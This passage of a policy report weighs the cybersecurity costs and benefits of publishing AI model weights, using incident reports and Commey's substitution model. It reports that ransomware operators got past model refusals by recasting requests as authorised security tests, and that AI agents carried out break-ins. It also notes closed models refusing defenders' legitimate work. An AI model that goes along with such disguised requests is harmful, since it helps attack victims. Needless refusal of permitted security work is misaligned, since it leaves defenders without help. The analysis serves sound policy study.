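It is much less clear which models attackers used. A 2024 audit had already found one of the PHP flaws, but PHP's maintainers set it aside because nobody could see how to exploit it. AI turned the theoretical problem into a working attack. News of the flaws then leaked. The maintainers released the fix a day early, on 21 October, but by then attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a leaked video and another security company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes early. Preventing this would have required better coordination, whichever models were available.

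Much of the immediate disruption came from website owners shutting down their servers as a precaution. Other incidents that month did more direct harm. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a French summary of an AI newsletter, lists an exposure of patient data at the American laboratory company Quest Diagnostics and the closure of the hosting company Zeabur after a breach of 321,810 accounts. Neither incident is evidence about open-weight models unless investigators establish what the attackers used.

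Closed and open-weight models can also contribute to the same attack. A defender may find a flaw with a closed model and publish a fix, and an attacker may use an open-weight model to turn the fix into an exploit. Silcock thinks administrators should assume that an exploit is in circulation as soon as anyone announces a security patch. If so, the more flaws defenders fix with closed models, the more chances attackers get against people who update slowly. Without the open-weight model, the attacker might use a closed one, do the work by hand or give up, and nobody knows how often each would happen.

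### Documented misuse

The best-documented misuse involves models that attackers used through hosted services. Anthropic has described criminals using Claude for extortion, and an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could describe these cases because the attackers' requests passed through its own systems.

In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar described an operation in which affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, targeted about 62 organisations. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents carried out the break-ins while a human operator approved each step. The records contained 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request as an authorised security test, which is also how an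 honest tester would describe the work.

The affiliates used commercial models through OpenRouter, which offers both open-weight and closed models, so it is unclear from this description which kind they used. This shows that criminals will use hosted models despite the risk of being monitored. Investigators discovered the operation because the attackers left a server exposed. The AI didn't make every step easy, and the attackers' logs recorded mixed results against security software. Stolen and reused passwords contributed most to their success.

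State-linked attackers use AI agents as well. Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, for attacks on more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 systems. In some cases, the group gained privileged access in under three hours. It used ARTEX, an open framework for automated penetration testing. ARTEX is software that directs a model, and that model may have been closed even though ARTEX is open.

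In another attack, an AI agent broke into DIVD, a Dutch non-profit that reports software flaws, and used two previously unknown flaws to take control of a system within seconds. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agent also stole data and moved on to other services. Victims can often tell from the speed and pattern of an attack that an agent was involved, but this evidence seldom identifies the model.

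### Why misuse of self-hosted models is harder to see

When criminals host a model themselves, only they have a record of what they do with it. Investigators might recover that record if the criminals expose a server by mistake, one of them leaks it, or the police seize their computers.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with self-hosted ones. Hosting companies notice 20 of the hosted attacks, and police seize computers that reveal the model used in two more of those and in two of the self-hosted attacks. The public might then hear of 22 hosted cases and two self-hosted ones. Criminals used both kinds of model equally, but readers of the reports could easily conclude that hosted models were the main problem.

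Criminals may also have little reason to self-host. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has, and rewording a request to a hosted model may be easier. But hardware is becoming less of a barrier. Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the full model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The lack of recorded cases could mean that private misuse is rare or that it is common and well hidden.

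### Who gains more?

Saxe is the most optimistic about wide access. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power. He also thinks defenders have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can get into any organisation without it. He notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime. In July, he wrote that "the sky is not falling", citing assessments by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's cybersecurity agency.

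This argument is more convincing about skilled attackers than about unskilled ones, who could gain new abilities. Epoch AI designed its Firefox study to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The companies' assessments also detect misuse of hosted models better than misuse of private copies. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe himself describes how private models could let criminals supervise teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in.

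Saxe would already give defenders strong closed models with monitoring, so his reasons for wanting more American open-weight models are mostly not about giving defenders better tools. He accepts that publishing stronger weights would help some attackers "in the shadows", but considers it more dangerous for Western companies to let models under Chinese control run commands on their servers. Someone could therefore agree with him about attack and defence and still prefer monitored closed models over published weights. Saxe could answer that monitored models sometimes refuse defenders' requests or become unavailable, as they did in the summer of 2026.

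Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". As The Next Web reports, he argues that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. He was responding to Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who had said that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Delangue's point applies best to software makers, because one fix from Mozilla can protect every Firefox user. A hospital can benefit from a fix without understanding the flaw, but it has to install the update. Hospitals often delay updates to avoid interrupting care, and some medical equipment can't easily be updated. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it protects those systems.

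Brian Williamson, a technology consultant, argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that determined attackers will get capable models anyway, so restrictions can at most delay them and may leave defenders behind. He also cites the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who expects AI to benefit defenders more in the end. But defenders can use a delay to prepare. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn sees the spread of GLM-5.3 Flash as a sign that the time to prepare is running out. jyn argues that frontier models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, so the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

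Dario Amodei rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he asks for tests before release to answer the question. His main example is biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. Software is more hopeful because a company can write and distribute a fix within days. However, a pre-release test can't show who will gain more, because it measures what a model can do and not how quickly hospitals, software makers and criminals will adopt it.

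Lambert became less confident after October. He stands by most of his argument, but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of turbulence. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. He still argues that finding an exploit is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack, for example, also needs a malicious website and visitors. An attacker with an AI agent may automate some of those steps too, but each one gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

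## When would fewer open releases cost more security than a rule gains?

A rule that reduces open releases weakens security overall if it mainly delays defenders while attackers find a comparable model elsewhere. It improves security if many attackers have no other source, or if the weights would do lasting damage that nobody could stop by recalling them. Researchers have measured few of the quantities that determine which case applies, but a simple mathematical model can show which ones matter most.

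### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other tools. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country's hospitals $500 million a year and would cost them $510 million if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk would be $10 million a year, even if criminals used the new model in attacks that did $200 million of damage, because they would have carried out most of those attacks anyway with older tools.

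The comparison depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own systems or only its competitors'. GLM-5.3 adds a lot to a world without AI, less to one that already has GLM-5.2, and very little once someone else has published an equally good model. If companies could also count the models they expect from competitors, each could excuse a reckless release by predicting similar releases from the others.

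The same paper recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. In the example, a 2% rise in damage to hospitals is $10 million, but a 2% rise in damage from a rare kind of attack might be a few thousand dollars.

Marginal risk is also usually expressed as a single total, which hides who gains from a release. A model that helps a thousand hospitals and ten gangs could have the same total as one that helps nobody.

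### Three groups and four policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates the people affected by a release into three groups:

- **Skilled attackers**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for another route if a developer withholds a model. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release.
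- **Opportunistic attackers** have few resources and attack mainly when a tool is cheap and easy to get.
- **Defenders** are the many organisations and software maintainers that could use the model to protect systems.

The developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies. It can keep the model on its own servers (controlled access), give it to selected defenders early and release the weights to everyone else later (defender-first), publish the weights immediately with safeguards such as trained refusals, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

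If the developer withholds the model, skilled attackers and defenders look for a substitute, another model good enough for the same job. A model may be a substitute for finding flaws but not for running a whole break-in. Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate, λ, of finding a substitute. The share of the group still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

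Commey's main example assumes, for illustration, a rate of 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. Defenders might be slower because a hospital, for example, has to follow the law and its purchasing rules and stay within its budget, whereas a gang can use a stolen account.

### What a release adds after one year

With these rates, the shares still without a substitute are:

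| Time since the developer withheld the model | Skilled attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 79% | 84% |
| One year | 39% | 50% |
| Three years | 6% | 12% |

If the developer had published the weights at the start, everyone in both groups could have had the model. Without publication, 61 of every 100 skilled attackers and 50 of every 100 defenders would have found a substitute within a year. At the one-year point, publication would therefore have made a difference to the other 39 attackers and 50 defenders.

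The expected gain for a group is qe^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more from publication because fewer of them would have found a substitute. At these rates, attackers would gain more only if the model were at least 28% more useful to them than to defenders. In Commey's example, it is about 16% more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95), so defenders still gain slightly more (0.47 against 0.43).

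### Opportunistic attackers and irreversible releases

Opportunistic attackers can change this result. They rarely have the means to find a substitute for a closed model, so their substitution rate may be close to zero and a release may give them nearly its full benefit. The damage from a release can also continue because nobody can recall the weights.

A release then improves security only if the defenders' gain is worth more than the two groups of attackers' gains and the cost of irreversibility combined. An example with invented values shows how close the result can be. Suppose that giving the model to every defender who lacks one would prevent $100 million of damage a year, and giving it to every skilled attacker who lacks one would cause $100 million. After one year:

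| Effect of publishing | Opportunistic attackers do little harm | Opportunistic attackers do more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that defenders prevent | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Damage by skilled attackers | −$39 million | −$39 million |
| Damage by opportunistic attackers | −$8 million | −$15 million |
| Expected cost of irreversibility | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Total | +$1 million | −$6 million |

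But a rate of zero for opportunistic attackers may be too low, because they can download another developer's weights. AISI found that open-weight models matched closed ones after four to seven months. Suppose a comparable open-weight model becomes available at a rate of two a year, which means an average wait of six months. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add, so the rates become 2.95 for skilled attackers, 2.70 for defenders and 2 for opportunistic attackers. After one year, 5% of skilled attackers, 7% of defenders and 14% of opportunistic attackers would still have no substitute.

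Publishing the model would then matter mostly in the first few months, for attackers and defenders alike. Being unable to recall the weights would also matter less, since a criminal who lost access to them could use another model's. The case for restricting a release is therefore stronger when the model is much more capable than any model with published weights than when it is one of several similar models.

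### How the ranking can reverse

If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, publishing a model's weights helps attackers more than defenders. If skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, 82% of the attackers and 22% of the defenders would still lack one after a year, so publication would help the attackers about 3.7 times as much. Good verified access could produce this pattern, because a hospital that can get a capable closed model in two days has less need for published weights.

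A model can also be so useful for attack that it hardly matters how long each side would wait for a substitute. In another of Commey's examples, skilled attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. Publication therefore helps attackers slightly more, adding 0.68 for them and 0.61 for defenders.

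If a hostile government already has an equally good model, withholding an open release does not limit that government, but it may weaken the defences of the hospitals it attacks. Restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage to make up for the lost defence.

Safeguards on published weights can be worthwhile even though skilled attackers remove them. Commey assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. If they deterred almost nobody but still blocked a hospital's requests, publishing the weights without them would be better.

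### What the simulations found

The full model adds up benefits and harms over time, with less weight on later ones. Harm grows faster as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. Under Commey's main set of assumptions, the defender-first policy scores −1.07, safeguarded open weights −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Higher scores are better, and the units have no meaning outside the model. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

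Commey then varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations and counted how often each policy came first. The exercise used a reference set of ranges and repeated the count with narrower and wider ones. The results for the reference and wide ranges were:

| Policy | Came first, reference ranges | Came first, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first | 31.3% | 23.7% |
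| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to test, so the 43.6% for safeguarded open weights isn't the probability that they are the best policy. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges, less than a quarter of its share with wide ranges. Someone could therefore support either side by choosing the ranges.

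How the simulation results varied with the assumptions is more informative than the totals. Controlled access came first in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly skilled attackers found substitutes mattered less, with controlled access's share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as participation by many independent defenders produced more extra protection.

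Commey's scores also include benefits of open weights such as privacy, competition and local control, only some of which help to stop attacks. If all four policies got the same credit for these benefits as controlled access does, Commey's formulas and main assumptions would put controlled access first at −1.46, ahead of defender-first at about −1.57 and safeguarded open weights at −1.85. Also removing the penalty for irreversibility would raise safeguarded open weights to −1.47, almost level with controlled access. On these assumptions, open weights rank above controlled access because of their wider benefits, not because they prevent more attacks.

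### Which inputs have been measured?

AISI's four-to-seven-month gap is the closest existing measure of how fast substitutes appear. But it measures when a comparable model exists, and a particular group may get access earlier or later. A state agency might steal the closed model in its first week, while a hospital might lack the hardware to run an open-weight one. Moonshot, for example, recommended at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

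Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, installed protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders take part, and how the cost of attack compares with the cost of defence
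- how often closed models block legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house.

Campbell and colleagues measured refusals in a student competition, and Hugging Face's investigation showed what can happen during a real attack, but neither provides a general rate. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Its records could eventually show how long fixes take, but the announcement gave no such results.

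### How long a head start do defenders need?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access as a race between defenders and attackers over the same software flaws, advancing in weekly steps. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is public. A better AI model makes each side more likely to complete a step in a given week, but it doesn't make users install patches faster.

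Defenders gain almost nothing if the developer gives a new model to everyone at once. Moving both attackers and defenders from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the modeled frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders' losses nearly unchanged. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders while attackers still had Opus 4.6 reduced the frequency to 0.26 and cut defenders' losses by more than a quarter.

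For that pair of models, the best head start was 24 weeks. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and it falls to 12 weeks if the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves. They based how quickly users install patches on industry data, in which fixing a flaw takes about 63 days on average. For the success rates, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from test results.

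The model also assumes that attackers can't get a substitute during the head start and that the defenders who need the head start get it. AISI's results suggest that a comparable open-weight model could appear before 168 days are up. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners.

Commey includes both the risk of a substitute and the time defenders need. If defenders put protection in place at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts w years, the chance that a defender finishes before both a skilled attacker's substitute and the public release is:

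μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

With Commey's rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for skilled attackers, the formula gives:

| Length of head start | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% |
| 168 days | 58% |
| One year | 70% |
| No public release | 72% |

Extending the head start beyond a year adds almost nothing, because by then usually either the defender has finished or an attacker has found a substitute. Working faster helps more, since defenders with a 168-day head start who doubled their speed would raise their chance of finishing in time from 58% to 79%.

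Z.ai planned to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, but Noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) dates their publication to 25 August, three days early. Z.ai's register of flaws gives some idea of the work defenders could do during the delay. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings, 2,383 of them still under embargo, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026). An embargo doesn't prove that a flaw is unpatched, and the register covers work by several organisations. But if many of those flaws were still unpatched a week later, when the weights came out, anyone who downloaded them could start looking for the flaws.

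The delay may still have helped the lab test the model and strengthen its safeguards. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said it was the first time to his knowledge that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights.

### Releasing in tiers

A tiered rule lets a developer widen access as evidence of safety builds up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that demonstrated safety should determine how open a model is, instead of ideology or commercial pressure. Concordia AI and Z.ai turned a similar idea into a procedure. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they sort models into three zones:

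- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer limits access at first, for example by hosting the model or letting only approved people download it.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and assesses the model again.

The developer has to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor use or withdraw the model later. The same hacking ability could therefore put a model in the yellow zone if its developer plans to publish the weights, but in the green zone if the developer plans to host it.

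Under the framework, a model should get the most testing when it is ahead of the best closed models and the least when it is well behind them. That comparison is a poor guide to what opportunistic attackers would gain from the model's release. A model that trails the best closed one by six months can still be the best one they can download, so it is better to compare it with weights that are already public.

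Release tiers are useful only if the developer might change its plans. It can fix or withhold a model after a bad result in an early tier, but it can't undo publication, the last tier. If a model enters the red zone after that, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses by the wider community. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, but Z.ai helped write the framework, so theirs is not an independent judgement of whether the stages worked.

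Developers could also use options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. For example, they could run part of the model on the user's computer and the rest on their own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that this slows the model down and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. Letting approved people download the full weights is simpler, but the restriction fails if the weights leak even once.

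Developers also don't share a safety standard. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish, after very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. A careful developer's yellow zone then protects people only until a less careful developer releases a similar model.

### Small risks that add up

If every developer compares its model with what is already available, small increases in damage can add up to a large one. In the earlier example, hospitals lose $500 million a year. If each new open release raises that loss by 2%, none of the first ten adds more than $12 million, and every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. After those ten releases, however, the hospitals lose about $610 million a year.

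The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies choose different baselines and often compare their models with competitors', so total risk can rise without anyone noticing. One remedy is for a regulator to keep a fixed baseline as well as a moving one, asking both how much a release adds to today's risk and how much risk has grown since, for example, January 2026.

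This objection is a good reason not to rely on marginal risk alone, but a limit on total risk has problems too. The developer whose release would cross the limit has to stop, even though earlier releases added most of the risk. If a company the rule doesn't cover then publishes a similar model, the total rises anyway. Benefits can also add up, since a flaw that defenders fix with one model stays fixed when the next one appears. A government could use a limit on total risk to decide how much to spend on defence or whether to seek an international agreement, and use marginal risk to decide on a particular release.

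### What strict liability and equal testing would change

Strict liability can charge developers for more than the marginal risk of publishing a model. In the $100 million example, publication adds $39 million of damage by skilled attackers and $8 million by opportunistic ones. But if all the skilled attackers used the published weights, including the 61% who would otherwise have found a substitute, victims could claim $108 million. Strict liability like the ARCH Act's would not deduct the damage attackers could have done with substitutes or the $50 million of damage that defenders prevented.

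The developer might therefore keep a model closed even when publishing it would improve security. The developer's liability could also be too small, because victims often can't prove which model an attacker used. If they could prove it in only a fifth of cases, the developer would pay about $22 million for a release that added $47 million of damage.

Charging developers for all the harm is better than a marginal test at dealing with small risks that add up. Ten developers whose models each add a little risk would together pay for all the attacks that victims could trace to those models.

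Commey points out that private incentives can lead companies to release weights too freely or too rarely. A company that publishes weights to win customers may ignore the harm to strangers. A company that sells access profits from keeping a model closed, whether or not this makes anyone safer, and doesn't bear the loss to defenders. Strict liability corrects only the first problem and could make the second worse. Gomes adds that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may push users towards channels with less oversight.

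Testing open-weight and closed models equally would require testing fine-tuned copies of the open-weight ones. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

A good test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly attackers would find a substitute or how many hospitals would use the weights. The right decision may therefore differ for two equally capable models. For example, if a new model can exploit 20% of the flaws in a test, blocking its release takes little from attackers when published models can already exploit 19%, but could give defenders valuable time when they can exploit only 2%.

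An equal test with a fixed pass mark would treat those two situations alike unless it also considered published models, in which case it would need a limit on total risk to prevent the slow rise described above. A well-designed test would probably leave defenders with more models than strict liability would, because a developer whose model passed could publish it without fearing unlimited liability for other people's crimes.

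### What evidence would settle the question?

The same rule could improve security in one year and reduce it in the next, depending on which models people can already download. These findings would count for or against each rule:

| Rule | Evidence of a net gain for cybersecurity | Evidence of a net loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Withheld models would have enabled many new attackers, who find no comparable weights abroad | Attackers switch to foreign weights within weeks, while hospitals lose models they were using |
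| Equal testing | Models that fail would give attackers abilities that no published model offers | Models fail although attackers can already download equally capable ones |
| Early access for defenders | Fixes reach most vulnerable systems before attackers get a comparable model | Most flaws are still open when the period ends, and defenders outside the programme have waited for nothing |
| Release in tiers | Early tiers reveal dangers that developers fix before they publish | Models pass through the tiers unchanged, or leak while law-abiding defenders wait |

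Developers and governments could start collecting this evidence now. When a developer withholds a model, it could record how many defenders get access, how long they take to install protection and how often the model refuses their requests. When investigators can tell which model attackers used, they could record it, along with whether a substitute was available at the time. Commey would reopen a release decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, people remove the safeguards or defenders fail to install the fixes they promised.

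The number of opportunistic attackers that a release would enable is the hardest figure to obtain, and it had a large effect on the ranking in Commey's simulations. Researchers could help estimate it by giving people with little security training either the new model or the best weights already available and comparing how far they get in a simulated attack. This would measure how much the model helps a novice, but not how many novices would want to commit a crime.
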